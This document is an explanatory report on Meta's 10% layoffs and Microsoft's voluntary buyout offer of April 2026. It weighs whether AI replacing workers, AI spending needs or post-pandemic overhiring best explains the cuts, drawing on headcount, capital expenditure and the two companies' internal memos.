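# Meta's 8,000 job cuts and Microsoft's buyout offer of April 2026

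## Meta and Microsoft before 2026: hiring, layoffs and AI spending

On April 23, 2026, Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, told its staff that it would lay off about 10% of them, roughly 8,000 people, and leave 6,000 open roles unfilled. The same day, Microsoft offered a voluntary buyout to about 7% of its employees in the United States. Both companies were very profitable and were spending more than ever on data centers and chips for artificial intelligence.

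People still disagree about AI's role in Meta's job cuts and Microsoft's buyout offer. The replacement explanation is that AI now does the work. The funding explanation is that the companies wanted the money for AI spending, whether or not AI could do anybody's job. AI may also have mattered little, and both companies may still have been undoing years of heavy hiring. Each view depends on assumptions about what was normal at Meta and Microsoft before 2026, so the earlier record matters.

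### Meta's hiring boom, layoffs and rehiring

Meta, then still named Facebook, had 44,942 employees at the end of 2019. The pandemic pushed people and advertisers online, and the company hired more staff to keep up. It reported 58,604 employees at the end of 2020 and 71,970 (Meta, 2022) at the end of 2021, a year in which revenue grew 37%. In 2022, revenue fell 1%, costs rose 23%, and operating income (profit before interest and tax) fell 38%. Headcount still rose, reaching 86,482 at the end of the year (Meta, 2023), nearly twice the number three years earlier.

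That peak is a little misleading because it still included most of the 11,000 people Meta had laid off in November 2022, about 13% of its workforce. Nearly all of them had dropped out of the count by March 2023, when Meta (2023) reported 77,114 employees. By then a second round of layoffs was under way. It cut another 10,000 people, four months after the first, according to *Meta could layoff 20% of its staff* (2026), an article on the technology news site SiliconANGLE. Headcount at the end of 2023 was 67,317, down 22% in a year but still about 50% higher than in 2019.

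Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, called 2023 the "Year of Efficiency". Meta gave up office buildings, canceled several data center projects and lowered its forecast of 2023 capital expenditure, its spending on long-lived assets, from $34–37 billion to $30–33 billion. It was cutting construction along with staff, whereas construction was soaring in 2026. This difference is the main reason to be careful about treating 2022 as a precedent for 2026.

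Meta recorded about $2.1 billion in severance and other personnel costs over the two years, or around $100,000 for each of the 21,000 people laid off. Its finances still recovered quickly, with revenue up 16%, costs up 1% and operating income up 62% in 2023.

Rehiring began almost at once. Meta told investors in February 2024 that it was behind on its hiring plans and would catch up, with a shift toward "higher-cost technical roles" (Meta, 2024). Headcount reached 74,067 at the end of that year and 78,865 at the end of 2025 (Meta, 2026). In two years Meta had added back about 11,500 people, more than half the number it had cut, though not for the same work. The 2025 hiring went mainly to advertising, infrastructure, regulatory compliance and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI group. Ten percent of 78,865 is about 7,900, close to the "roughly 8,000" job cuts of April 2026.

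### Microsoft's layoffs and its flat headcount

Microsoft's hiring boom was shorter than Meta's, and its cutbacks were harder to see in its headcount. *Microsoft offers to buy out 7% of its workforce* (2026), an article in the trade magazine HCAMag, gives the company's headcount on June 30 of each year, the last day of its fiscal year. The total rose from 181,000 in 2021 to 221,000 in 2022. Microsoft announced 10,000 layoffs in January 2023, but its headcount that June was again 221,000. It rose to 228,000 in 2024, after Microsoft bought the games publisher Activision Blizzard and took on its staff.

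The next large cuts came in 2025. Microsoft laid off about 6,000 people in May, a few hundred more in June, and close to 4% of its workforce on July 2. O'Brien (2025) calculates the July cut at about 9,100 people in *Xbox CEO says latest job cuts ‘follow Microsoft’s lead’*, a report for the Associated Press. The total usually cited for the year is about 15,000.

O'Brien thought it unlikely that new hiring had kept pace with the losses. Four weeks later, Microsoft reported in its annual filing that it had 228,000 employees on June 30, 2025, including 125,000 in the US. The rounded total was the same as a year before. It probably overstates how many staff remained after the cuts, because some people laid off in May may still have been on the payroll and the July cuts came two days after the count. Still, Microsoft mostly hadn't shrunk up to mid-2025, despite its layoffs. HCAMag's table shows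 no fall in headcount in any year, although its caption refers to "falling headcount".

Most of the explanations people argued over in 2026 were already circulating in the summer of 2025. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, had talked in April 2025 of "reducing layers with fewer managers", and the company kept giving that explanation. But in May, most of the nearly 2,000 people who lost jobs around its Seattle-area headquarters worked in software engineering and product management, which raised worries that Microsoft's own code-writing tools were replacing some of its programmers. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, had said that software wrote "maybe 20, 30%" of the code in some of the company's projects. Dan Ives, an analyst at the brokerage Wedbush, said of the July layoffs, "I think they overhired over the years."

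### Capital expenditure beside headcount

Headcount fluctuated while spending on data centers rose sharply. The figures below come from the companies' annual results, as reported by HCAMag for Microsoft's headcount before 2025 and its spending in 2021 and 2022.

| Year | Meta headcount (December) | Meta capital expenditure | Microsoft headcount (June) | Microsoft capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
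| 2021 | 71,970 | $19.2 billion | 181,000 | $20.6 billion |
| 2022 | 86,482 | $32.0 billion | 221,000 | $23.9 billion |
| 2023 | 67,317 | $28.1 billion | 221,000 | $28.1 billion |
| 2024 | 74,067 | $39.2 billion | 228,000 | $44.5 billion |
| 2025 | 78,865 | $72.2 billion | 228,000 | $64.6 billion |

The columns are not perfectly comparable. Microsoft's fiscal years end six months before Meta's, and Meta's capital expenditure includes principal payments on finance leases (long leases that work much like buying on credit), whereas Microsoft's covers only cash additions to property and equipment. These differences don't change the overall trends much. Between 2022 and 2025, Meta's capital expenditure more than doubled while its headcount fell 9%. Microsoft's capital expenditure rose to 2.7 times its 2022 level while its headcount grew 3%. Meta's capital expenditure per employee rose from about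 $267,000 in 2021 to about $916,000 in 2025.

Meta also spent more than it had planned in 2025. In January it expected to spend $60–65 billion that year (Meta, 2025). By the summer it had raised the range to $66–72 billion (Meta, 2025), and it ended up spending just above $72 billion.

The table's figures up to 2025 don't seem to show money moving from people to machines, at least in total. Meta added staff in the two years when its capital expenditure grew fastest. Whether money moved that way in 2026 depends partly on how each kind of spending is recorded in the accounts.

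### How a $100 server reaches the accounts

Suppose a company buys a server for $100 and expects it to last five years. The $100 is **capital expenditure** (capex), money spent on a long-lived asset. The company pays the full $100 in the first year but subtracts $20 from its profit each year for five years. That yearly charge is **depreciation**.

If the company instead spends the $100 on wages, that is an **operating expense**, or running cost, and it lowers profit by the full $100 in the year the company incurs it. (The electricity to run the server is also an operating expense.) A dollar spent on wages therefore lowers first-year profit five times as much as a dollar spent on servers, though both use the same amount of cash.

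**Free cash flow** is the cash a business generates from its operations, less capital expenditure. A company that generates $150 from operations and buys the $100 server has free cash flow of $50 that year. If it generates the same amount the next year and buys nothing, its free cash flow is $150, though the $20 charge still reduces its profit.

If a company buys a $100 server every year and spreads the cost of each over five years, its depreciation is $20 in the first year, $40 in the second and $100 in the fifth. Depreciation therefore lags spending, and when spending is growing, depreciation keeps rising for years after the cash is spent. Meta was at an early stage of this increase. Its depreciation and amortization (the same treatment for intangible assets) came to $18.6 billion in 2025, against capital expenditure of $72.2 billion, so most of that year's capital spending had not yet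 been deducted from profit. Microsoft's charge, which also covers some other items, rose from $13.9 billion in fiscal 2023 to $34.2 billion in fiscal 2025.

The lifetime is an estimate, and companies can revise it. In January 2025 Meta lengthened the assumed life of certain servers and network equipment to five and a half years, which it expected to lower that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. On the $100 server, going from five years to five and a half cuts the annual charge from $20 to about $18, though neither charge is a cash payment. Microsoft writes off computer equipment over two to six years.

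Free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure, shows the strain sooner. Meta's operating cash flow rose from $91.3 billion in 2024 to $115.8 billion in 2025, but its free cash flow fell from $52.1 billion to $43.6 billion because capital expenditure rose by more. Microsoft's free cash flow, calculated the same way, fell from $74.1 billion in fiscal 2024 to $71.6 billion in fiscal 2025. Meta still spent $26.3 billion on buying back its own shares in 2025, and it also borrowed, which roughly doubled its long-term debt to $58.7 billion.

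Both companies pay staff partly in shares, which complicates any estimate of what a layoff saves. Those awards count as an expense ($20.4 billion at Meta in 2025) without an equal cash payment to the employee, so ending a job may add more to profit than to cash.

Meta warned investors in mid-2025 that infrastructure would be the largest source of growth in its 2026 costs, with a "sharp acceleration" in depreciation, and that employee pay would be the second largest. A company can change its spending on pay quickly, while depreciation on servers it already owns is more or less fixed. This makes it reasonable to think, even before comparing the amounts, that job cuts could help fund AI spending.

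### AI agents and the expectations of early 2026

The replacement explanation instead requires AI that can do all or a good part of a job. By the start of 2026 executives hoped that **AI agents**, AI systems that carry out tasks of several steps with little human direction, could do this. Unlike a chatbot, which answers one question at a time, an agent takes a goal, picks the steps, uses software tools to carry them out and returns a result.

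In Microsoft's *2025 Annual Report*, Nadella described an agent in the company's office software that, when asked for a full analysis of a set of sales data, chooses the formulas, creates new spreadsheets and draws the charts. He wrote that GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, can carry out coding tasks in the background. He also described a new way of working inside Microsoft, with broader jobs and fewer handoffs between people. Big teams spend much of their time on handoffs, so they are harder to justify if one person with agents can take a project from start to finish.

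Zuckerberg made that argument outright on Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026) on January 28. He told investors that agents were starting to "really work" and that single talented people were finishing projects that had once needed big teams. He expected AI to begin changing work dramatically in 2026, and said that Meta was "flattening teams". Susan Li, the finance chief, said that output per engineer had risen 30% since the beginning of 2025, mostly because of coding agents, with a big jump in the last quarter. Output among the heaviest users of the tools had risen 80% in a year.

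If the 30% is right, 77 engineers could do what 100 did before. This is weak support for the explanation that AI is replacing workers, because Li did not say how Meta measures output, and more code is not necessarily more useful software. The figure also covers only engineers. At Microsoft, 80,000 of the 228,000 employees worked in product research and development, and a gain in programming is little evidence of a similar gain among the 44,000 in sales and marketing. Microsoft's customers had bought only 15 million paid seats for its workplace AI assistant by January 2026, HCAMag noted, about 3% of the 450 million commercial subscribers to its office software.

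A company whose engineers produce 30% more can employ fewer of them, or it can keep them all and build more. Other firms were already choosing cuts. Block, the payments company, announced in February that it would shed almost half its staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI tools would replace many of them. In January, Zuckerberg had publicly favored building more, saying Meta would "get a lot more done". Meta forecast the same day that its capital expenditure would rise to $115–135 billion in 2026 and that its pay bill would also rise, partly because it still planned to hire.

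## January to April 2026: Meta plans smaller teams built around AI

In January 2026, Zuckerberg told investors that AI would let Meta "get a lot more done". The same month, at their annual leadership retreat at his compound in Hawaii, he and his top executives drew up a plan to run many of Meta's teams with far fewer people. They code-named it **Project OT**, short for Organization Transformation.

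Katie Paul (2026) first made Project OT public on August 26 in a Reuters article, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*. According to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, her investigation drew on scores of internal documents, posts and recordings, and on interviews with more than 20 people who knew the company. Meta confirmed the main points of the plan.

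### Research trips and pilots in 2025

Meta executives were interested in very small teams before the retreat. In 2025 Alex Schultz, Meta's chief data officer, and Naomi Gleit, its head of product, visited Asia and admired how startups there had built their organizational charts around AI, three people familiar with the trips told Reuters. *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, quotes the Reuters account. Meta executives also commissioned research into how AI startups organize themselves and set up pilots to find out what being "AI native" would mean at Meta.

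Gleit gave Reuters a slightly different account in June 2026. She said she had spent "quite a bit of time" in Meta's Singapore office and that its practices had inspired some teams in California and New York. She also said many of the ideas had come from the bottom up. Both accounts could be true, but they differ on whether executives imported the design or adopted something staff were already trying.

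Arise News' *Meta’s AI Workforce Revolution Falters As Zuckerberg Scraps Second Layoff Wave*, a condensed version of the Reuters investigation, describes one of the pilots. The pilot had five "tech pods", each with two or three engineers and a designer, for a total of 15 to 20 people. The pods were to build prototypes in four-week sprints instead of following the usual six-month planning cycle. Ime Archibong, a vice president of product management, compared this to a fast break in basketball, which gives a team more and better shots. He expected AI tools to let Meta explore more ideas at less cost.

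Archibong argued for getting more from a given group of people, much as Zuckerberg did to investors. That argument didn't require Meta to cut any jobs.

By October (presumably 2025, since the investigation appeared the following August), an internal post titled the "AI-Native Playbook" was encouraging other teams to adopt the model. So the executives who met in Hawaii already had a template for the teams they wanted. Project OT added layoffs and a plan to apply the template widely.

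### How a pod was supposed to work

A traditional Meta product team had 10 to 20 specialists, such as engineers, designers and product managers. The playbook replaced it with a **pod** of three to five people who all had the title "builder". For example, an engineer might do some of the design, using AI tools to make up for missing expertise.

A smaller group also needs less coordination. A team of 15 has 105 pairs of colleagues who might need to talk, while a pod of four has six. Software would handle some of the remaining coordination, with "agent-assisted analysis" helping to decide each day's priorities, according to Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*.

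The playbook also removed layers of middle management. According to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, pods would report to a single unit head with 30 to 50 staff. At three to five people per pod, each unit head would have about six to 17 pods. Meta called this a "village approach", in which pod leaders handled the daily work and unit heads looked after the larger group. Human resources staff and "AI systems" would support the unit heads. Meta declined to tell Reuters what "AI systems" meant, but said that people, not AI, decided performance ratings and promotions.

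AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees. The remaining staff would work in groups that one planning document called "talent-dense" and supervise the AI "virtual workers". Meta also started a human resources initiative to identify "Irreplaceable Talent".

A pod may not be able to do the work of a full team. Gergely thinks a healthy on-call rota, in which engineers take turns responding to failures, needs at least six people, which is more than a pod has. If one member of a five-person pod is on vacation, another is sick and a third has an appointment, two people are left to do everything. A team that shrinks also loses what the departing members knew about its systems. He accepts that a tiny team can decide faster and communicate more easily, particularly if its members are very senior and know their field well.

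He also questions the comparison with startups. Companies with small AI-based teams mostly got that way by growing slowly, without mass layoffs. They never had to hand four members of a 15-person team the systems that the whole team had built and maintained. That handover is probably a worse problem for the plan than the on-call rota, which pods could share.

James Stanier, a technology chief at the software company Nordhealth, had a different worry. He told LeadDev, a site for engineering managers, that a manager with 50 reports who still handles every question and decision becomes a terrible bottleneck. Meta was already setting up a new AI unit with that kind of ratio under Maher Saba, a vice president at Reality Labs, its hardware division. Pod leaders partly address this problem, since they make the daily decisions. But a unit of 40 people in pods of four would have ten pod leaders, so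 it isn't clear how much management would be eliminated and how much would continue under a new title.

### The 60% scenarios and the two waves

A team of 15 could split into three pods of five without layoffs. But two people familiar with Project OT told Paul that, during scenario planning for the project, executives considered shrinking many teams by as much as 60%. Meta later confirmed the figure for some teams.

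A 60% cut, the deepest scenario, would reduce a team of ten to a pod of four. It would leave eight people from a team of 20, so replacing each team of that size with a single pod would have required a larger cut.

To keep output the same after a 60% cut, each remaining employee would have to produce two and a half times as much. Li, the finance chief, had reported a 30% gain in output per engineer since the start of 2025, and an 80% gain among the heaviest users of coding tools. Unless Meta was willing to drop a lot of work, the scenarios with the deepest cuts depended on AI agents that it didn't have in January but expected to have later.

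Meta would have laid off some of the people removed from teams and offered others roles in new units. It also planned to close open roles and push out people it considered poor performers. One human resources executive projected a reduction at least as large as the cuts of around 25% that Meta made in late 2022 and early 2023, according to an internal document that Paul cites. A quarter of Meta's workforce at the end of 2025 was about 19,700 people.

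The 60% and 25% figures are compatible because they cover different groups. If all 19,700 jobs had come from teams that shrank by 60%, those teams would have held about 42% of Meta's staff. This is only a consistency check, since the real share would depend on how many people moved to other units and how many teams had smaller cuts.

Meta planned to restructure in two waves, in May and November. The May wave cut about 10% of the workforce. If the human resources projection covered layoffs in both waves, the November wave would have had to cut roughly another 15%, or nearly 12,000 people. Zuckerberg called off the November wave on May 19, apparently before leaders had worked out how many people would lose their jobs.

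Gergely guesses that Meta planned to lay off 30–40% of the whole company. The internal projection had no stated upper limit, so it doesn't rule out his figure, but it gives no reason to prefer it to 25%.

### Meta's response to the investigation

Meta confirmed that Project OT existed and described it as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move staff into priority areas, such as producing training data for AI models. It also confirmed the two waves. Meta said the 60% figure applied to scenarios for certain teams and that the exercise left out several major units, which it declined to name. It also said that redeploying staff was always an option and that it had never intended to cut 60% of its entire workforce.

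Meta said in a statement quoted by Arise News that it had asked some teams to look at the possible effects of "redeployments, open role closures and cuts". It said it had not gone ahead with every scenario, "and it was never assumed we would".

Most of this fits what Paul reported. She wrote about cutting many teams, not the whole company, by as much as 60%, so in its firmest denial Meta rejected a claim she didn't make. She also wrote that some employees would get roles in new units. Paul and Meta still differ on whether the scenarios covered "many" teams or only "some", and on how likely executives were to carry out the harshest ones. Meta didn't say which units it left out, which makes these differences harder to judge.

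Project OT included the months for the layoffs, a projection of their overall size and a design for the remaining teams, so it was more than a thought experiment. By March, senior leaders had instructions to start planning cuts. Still, Meta is right that a scenario is not a decision, because companies do model options they never intend to choose. Gergely goes too far when he treats the 60% reductions as a goal leaders had set.

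The plan supports both main explanations of the job cuts. The replacement explanation fits the documents about agents doing the daily work, although Meta was planning for AI that could do the work and did not yet have it. The funding explanation fits Meta's own description, which includes cutting costs and moving people into AI development. AI was part of the planning from the start, so the plan does not fit the third possibility, that AI had little to do with the cuts and Meta was still just reversing its hiring boom, though Meta may have been glad to do that too.

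### Smaller cuts in early 2026

Meta was already laying off employees while it planned the larger cuts. By mid-April it had laid off thousands that year in Reality Labs, sales and recruiting, in the US and abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Cut 10% of Global Staff in May, Reuters Reports* (2026). In March, Meta cut several hundred jobs in the same three areas, according to the news aggregator Particle News.

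Meta presented the March cuts as routine. In a statement reproduced by daily.dev, a site for software developers, a spokesperson said that Meta's teams "regularly restructure" and that the company was trying to find other openings for the people affected. Meta offered some of them new roles, a few of which required them to move.

These smaller cuts are weak evidence about AI either way, because a company that expects to hire less needs fewer recruiters regardless of what its software can do. But they suggest that Meta was becoming less keen on hiring, only weeks after it told investors it still planned to add staff.

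Meta was experimenting with "AI-native pods" in February, Gergely writes, and Business Insider obtained an internal memo about a pilot in Reality Labs. About 1,000 employees working on developer tools were to get the titles "AI Builder", "AI Pod Lead" or "AI Org Lead", according to The Decoder's *Meta tests new way of working with "AI-native pods" to boost productivity*. The pilot's goal, according to the memo, was a big improvement in productivity and product quality. When asked about it, Meta pointed to Zuckerberg's public remarks about AI changing how people work.

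According to Particle News, leaked documents also showed that Meta wanted 65% of its engineers to write more than 75% of their code with AI in the first half of 2026, and that managers would consider employees' use of AI in performance reviews. Meta can easily raise AI use by telling engineers to use it, so reaching the coding target wouldn't show whether a team of four can do the work of ten.

### The leaks of March and April

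On March 13, Paul, Horwitz and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Meta was planning layoffs that could affect 20% or more of its workforce. A 20% cut would have affected nearly 16,000 people. Their three sources said Meta had not set a date or settled the size of the layoffs. Two said top executives had told other senior leaders to start planning how to cut back.

The sources said Meta was cutting jobs to offset the cost of its AI infrastructure and to prepare for workers becoming more efficient with AI. People later argued over which reason explained the cuts, but the first report of the layoffs gave both.

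Meta's spending on AI gave it a reason to look for money. Paul and colleagues noted that it planned to invest $600 billion in data centers by 2028 and had offered some AI researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars over four years. It was also paying at least $2 billion for Manus, an AI startup. Meta had a reason to keep spending because work on its own AI models was going badly. It had abandoned Behemoth, the largest version of its Llama 4 model, in 2025, and Avocado, the model it was building in early 2026, had performed worse than expected.

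Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, called the story "speculative reporting about theoretical approaches", which did not quite deny it. Meta used roughly the same defense in August, when it described Project OT's harsher options as scenarios. But senior leaders were planning layoffs, as the story reported, so "speculative" was a poor description of it.

The 20% figure was about twice the cut Meta made in May, but the reports may still have been accurate. They described plans that could still change, and a total of 20% or more over the year would be consistent with two waves of cuts and with the human resources projection. The reporters may have heard about the whole restructuring before the public knew it had two parts.

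Meta's leaders mostly avoided discussing the story with ordinary employees, according to the technology news site TechSpot. They told senior managers to say that jobs would "evolve" because of AI. Reuters saw the document with these talking points, according to Politis. After a report that a fifth of them might lose their jobs, and with no real answer from the company, many employees began to suspect that the push to automate work was a way to cut staff.

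The second leak was much more specific. On Friday, April 17, Reuters reported that Meta would lay off about 10% of its staff, or 8,000 people, on May 20, with more cuts to follow in the second half of the year. A Meta spokesperson declined to comment, Bloomberg Law reported that evening. On April 23, Meta gave its staff the same 10% figure.

### What outsiders knew in April

Much of the plan had become public piece by piece before Meta confirmed the layoffs, but the name Project OT and the most drastic scenarios were still not public.

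| What became public | Date in 2026 | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of "flattening teams" | January 28 | Zuckerberg announced it himself |
| Pod pilot with about 1,000 Reality Labs staff | By March | Pointed to Zuckerberg's remarks |
| Possible layoffs of 20% or more | March 13 | Called the report speculative |
| Layoffs of 10% in May, with more later in the year | April 17 | Declined to comment |
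| Project OT, the 60% scenarios, the November wave and the human resources projection | August 26 | Confirmed the project, the scenarios and both waves |

In April, outsiders had no document connecting the pods to the number of people Meta wanted to remove. Zuckerberg's talk of small teams hinted at a connection, and the March report mentioned efficiency from AI, but someone could still reasonably have seen the pods as a productivity experiment in one division and the layoffs as a separate attempt to save money. The August investigation supplied the connection, four months after people had started arguing about why Meta was cutting jobs.

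## April 23, 2026: what the two companies told their staff

Microsoft's memo went out first. In it, Amy Coleman, the company's chief people officer, told staff on April 23 about a retirement offer and changes to bonuses and stock awards. By early afternoon Eastern time, Janelle Gale, Meta's chief people officer, had confirmed the layoffs that Reuters had reported six days earlier. *Meta, Microsoft look to trim workforces amid heavy AI spending* (Wagner and Ford, 2026) noted that both companies were due to publish quarterly results on April 29.

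### Meta's memo

Business Today's *'Letting go of meaningful contributors'* (2026) reproduces Gale's short memo in full. Meta would lay off "around 10% of the company" on May 20 and close "about 6,000 open roles". Anyone losing a job would get an email that day at their work and personal addresses, and would receive severance pay. Gale wrote that Meta would normally have settled more details before telling everyone, but "since this has leaked, I want to share what I can right now". She admitted this left staff with "nearly a month of ambiguity" and said she couldn't tell them much more until later in May.

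Meta therefore announced the size and date of the layoffs before it was ready to say whose jobs would go. This counts slightly against the explanation that AI had replaced these workers, because Meta could have listed the jobs AI had already taken over and added them up. But leaders may have had a list they weren't ready to share, and a company can also set a target first and ask each department to meet it.

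Gale said the layoffs would help Meta "run the company more efficiently" and "offset the other investments we're making", which she called "not an easy tradeoff". She didn't name the investments, but they were almost certainly in AI. Meta had forecast capital expenditure of up to $135 billion for 2026, and it was scaling back Reality Labs, the other obvious candidate, as Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR in *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff*. Ruwitch also described two recent court defeats, but a penalty isn't an investment, and the $375 million that one of them could cost Meta is about 0.3% of the capital expenditure forecast.

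The word "offset" is strong evidence for the funding explanation, because it comes from Meta's own account of the cuts. "Efficiently" is harder to interpret. It could refer to AI tools, but Gale called the layoffs part of a "continued effort", and Meta had been talking about efficiency since 2023, well before it had useful AI agents.

The memo doesn't mention AI, pods or a second wave of layoffs. Reporters supplied the connection to AI. Bloomberg's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026) attributed the layoffs to efficiency and the need to offset AI spending, which is the funding explanation. CNN's *Meta to cut 8,000 jobs, 10% of staff* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) cited Zuckerberg's January remark about talented individuals doing the work of big teams, which leans toward the explanation that AI is replacing workers.

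AI-based teams seem to have had a part in the decision, even though Gale's April memo didn't mention them. Project OT had combined them with layoffs since January. The Star's *Exclusive-Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (2026) reports that Gale wrote in another memo, shortly before the May layoffs, that many parts of Meta could now "operate with a flatter structure with smaller teams". She may have kept the April memo brief because the leak had rushed her, or because she thought that talk of AI would upset people even more.

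In 2025, according to Eadicicco and Duffy, Meta cut about 5% of its staff, described those workers as its "lowest performers" and planned to refill many of their jobs. In the April 2026 memo, Gale instead wrote that the people leaving had made "meaningful contributions", and Meta was also closing vacancies. It wanted fewer jobs this time, which either AI explanation could account for.

### How many jobs Meta was cutting

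The figure of 8,000 layoffs is a rounded estimate, since the memo gives only a percentage. Meta had 77,986 employees at the end of March, according to HR Reporter's *Meta reassigning 7,000 workers to AI roles amid layoffs*. Ten percent of that is about 7,800, the number in *Meta is laying off 10% of its entire staff next month* (2026), a Business Insider article reposted by Business News Orange County. Gale's "around 10%" is also imprecise, since half a percentage point either way is about 390 people.

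The figure of 6,000 open roles does come from the memo. Nobody held these jobs, so closing them wouldn't reduce Meta's headcount or its current pay bill. It would only stop both from growing as planned. If Meta had expected to fill all 6,000 and keep all its existing staff, it would end up with about 14,000 fewer people than planned, or 18% of its March headcount.

### Microsoft's memo

Coleman's tone was much warmer. She wrote that many of the eligible employees had spent years or decades "shaping Microsoft into what it is today", and she offered a "one-time Voluntary Retirement Program" to those "considering their next chapter". Warren (2026) quoted these lines for The Verge in *Microsoft offers voluntary retirement to long-serving employees*. The offer was for US staff whose combined age and years of service met a minimum. They would receive the details on May 7.

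In the same memo, Microsoft changed how it rewards the people who stay. Managers would choose from five levels of pay award instead of nine, and they could decide stock awards separately from cash bonuses. The two had previously moved together, which limited managers' freedom to give someone more stock. Warren thought the change could help Microsoft keep talented staff after several executives had left. He added that it didn't bring back "stack ranking", an unpopular system in which managers had to grade their staff on a curve.

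In the passages that Warren and Bloomberg quoted, Coleman didn't mention AI or the cost of data centers. The closest she came to giving a business reason was saying that she had "never seen the company move with this level of urgency and pace" and that keeping up that pace would require "simplifying". Wagner and Ford wrote that both companies were trying to offset heavy AI spending. They could cite Gale's memo for Meta, but the claim about Microsoft was their own interpretation. It is reasonable given Microsoft's spending, but less well supported.

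### Where the figure of 8,750 came from

Microsoft told its staff only that the offer applied to a "small percentage of our US employees". Bloomberg's *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to About 7% of US Workers* (2026) got the 7% from an anonymous person familiar with the planning. Bloomberg multiplied it by Microsoft's June 2025 US headcount of 125,000, which gives 8,750 employees. CNBC also reported the 7%, and Microsoft didn't dispute it. A Microsoft spokesperson said CNBC's article "includes the available details", according to HRO's *Microsoft to offer voluntary buyouts to eligible US employees*.

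The result is a rough estimate, because "about 7%" could mean anything from 6.5% to 7.5%, or roughly 8,100 to 9,400 people. The headcount was also ten months old, taken just before the large layoffs of July 2025.

Microsoft's figure of 8,750 is the number of employees who could accept the buyout. If all of them did, Microsoft would lose just under 4% of its 228,000 employees worldwide, compared with 10% at Meta. If half did, it would lose about 2%. Bloomberg's headline, *Meta, Microsoft Plan Cuts, Buyouts That May Affect 23,000 Jobs* (2026), obscured this distinction. Its total seems to combine 8,000 layoffs, 6,000 open roles and 8,750 eligible employees, which add up to 22,750. Of these, only the 8,000 were people either company had decided to lay off.

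### Was the buyout a first?

CNBC described the offer as the first voluntary buyout in Microsoft's 51-year history, according to Reuters' *Microsoft plans first voluntary employee buyout, CNBC reports* (2026). Bloomberg's source said only that Microsoft had never done buyouts "of this scale".

Bloomberg's version is more accurate, because Microsoft had paid people to leave voluntarily before. In April 2025, Coleman announced a program for employees the company considered underperformers. They had five days to choose between a performance improvement plan and leaving with 16 weeks' pay, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Offers Underperformers Cash To Quit* (2025).

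Microsoft's French subsidiary also set out to cut 206 of its 1,800 jobs through voluntary departures in 2023, according to *Microsoft, Internal restructuring in France* (2023), a factsheet from Eurofound, the European Union's agency for living and working conditions. In 2025 the subsidiary agreed with unions to end another 200 jobs by mutual consent, 148 of them managerial. Eurofound's *Microsoft, Internal restructuring in France* (2025) links these cuts to the rapid deployment of AI and reports that management justified them by citing $80 billion of additional investment, driven by AI. Management's argument is close to the one Gale made at Meta seven months later, and much more explicit than anything reporters quoted from Coleman's memo.

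Microsoft's April 2026 offer of retirement to thousands of US employees, regardless of performance, was new. *Microsoft to offer voluntary retirement to thousands of US employees* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Microsoft called the program a company first.

### The share price falls

Microsoft's shares closed down nearly 4% that Thursday, and Meta's closed down more than 2%. Semafor's *Expect more tech layoffs* (2026) noted that investors had welcomed earlier layoffs. It said a sell-off might make sense if the companies were desperately trading employees for data centers, but it rejected that view of the cuts. The order of events gives a simpler explanation for the fall, at least for Microsoft.

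| Time (US Eastern) | News | Share prices |
|---|---|---|
| Before trading opened | Investors react to results from IBM and ServiceNow | Microsoft down 1.8% |
| 10:00 a.m. | Software shares fall further | Microsoft down 3.45% |
| 11:54 a.m. | Bloomberg reports the buyout, after CNBC | |
| 1:35 p.m. | Bloomberg reports Meta's memo | S&P 500 index down 0.7% a minute later |
| Close | | Microsoft down nearly 4%, Meta more than 2%, S&P 500 0.4% |

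Software stocks were falling before trading opened because investors feared that new AI tools would take business from established software firms (Agarwal and Chauhan, 2026, *US software stocks slide as IBM, ServiceNow results reignite AI disruption fears*). ServiceNow lost 17.8% that day, its worst ever, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Sinks as Software Stocks Slump*. Microsoft also fell, which Briefing.com's market update *Software stocks looking soft* (2026) attributed to the IBM and ServiceNow results.

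Reuters' summary of the CNBC report is marked 10:32 a.m. without a time zone, but in any mainland US time zone that is after the 10:00 price. CNBC must have published somewhat earlier, so a few investors may have known about the buyout offer by 10:00. Most of that day's fall in Microsoft's share price had already happened by then, though, and the buyout probably had little to do with it. Investors were worried about what AI would do to Microsoft's products.

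Meta's fall is harder to explain. Its shares did worse than the market. *Stocks retreat from record highs as Tesla weighs on Wall Street* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by QOSHE, put the S&P 500 down 0.7% at 1:36 p.m., and the market partly recovered after that. The memo could have contributed to Meta's fall, but investors had known about the 10% cut and its date since April 17. The main news for them was that Meta was closing 6,000 open roles, which should have lowered their estimates of its costs.

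Investors had other worries that day. Tesla fell 3.6% after announcing a big increase in capital spending, and Meta, another heavy spender, was about to report its own results. Oil prices also jumped because of the war with Iran, and the S&P 500 was down 1.3% at one point, according to Newsday (2026). Meta's shares rose 2.5% the next day (The Motley Fool, 2026), reversing most or all of the loss, so the fall is poor evidence that investors disliked the layoffs.

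### A forced cut and a choice

Meta decided how many people to lay off and which ones. It announced the layoffs 27 days ahead, but staff wouldn't learn until May 20 whether they were among the one in ten losing their jobs. Microsoft's eligible employees would get their terms after two weeks and then have 30 days to decide, according to Shein (2026) in *Microsoft Offers First-Ever Retirement Buyouts to Thousands of Employees*. Shein notes that buyouts are common in manufacturing and telecoms, whereas technology companies have preferred layoffs.

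A layoff gives the company more control than a buyout but also more legal risk. Domenique Camacho Moran, an employment lawyer, says in *More than 90,000 tech workers have been laid off this year* (Munis, 2026) that employers have to assess each person's skills and performance to reduce the risk of a lawsuit. With a buyout, the employer doesn't have to tell anyone that their work is poor.

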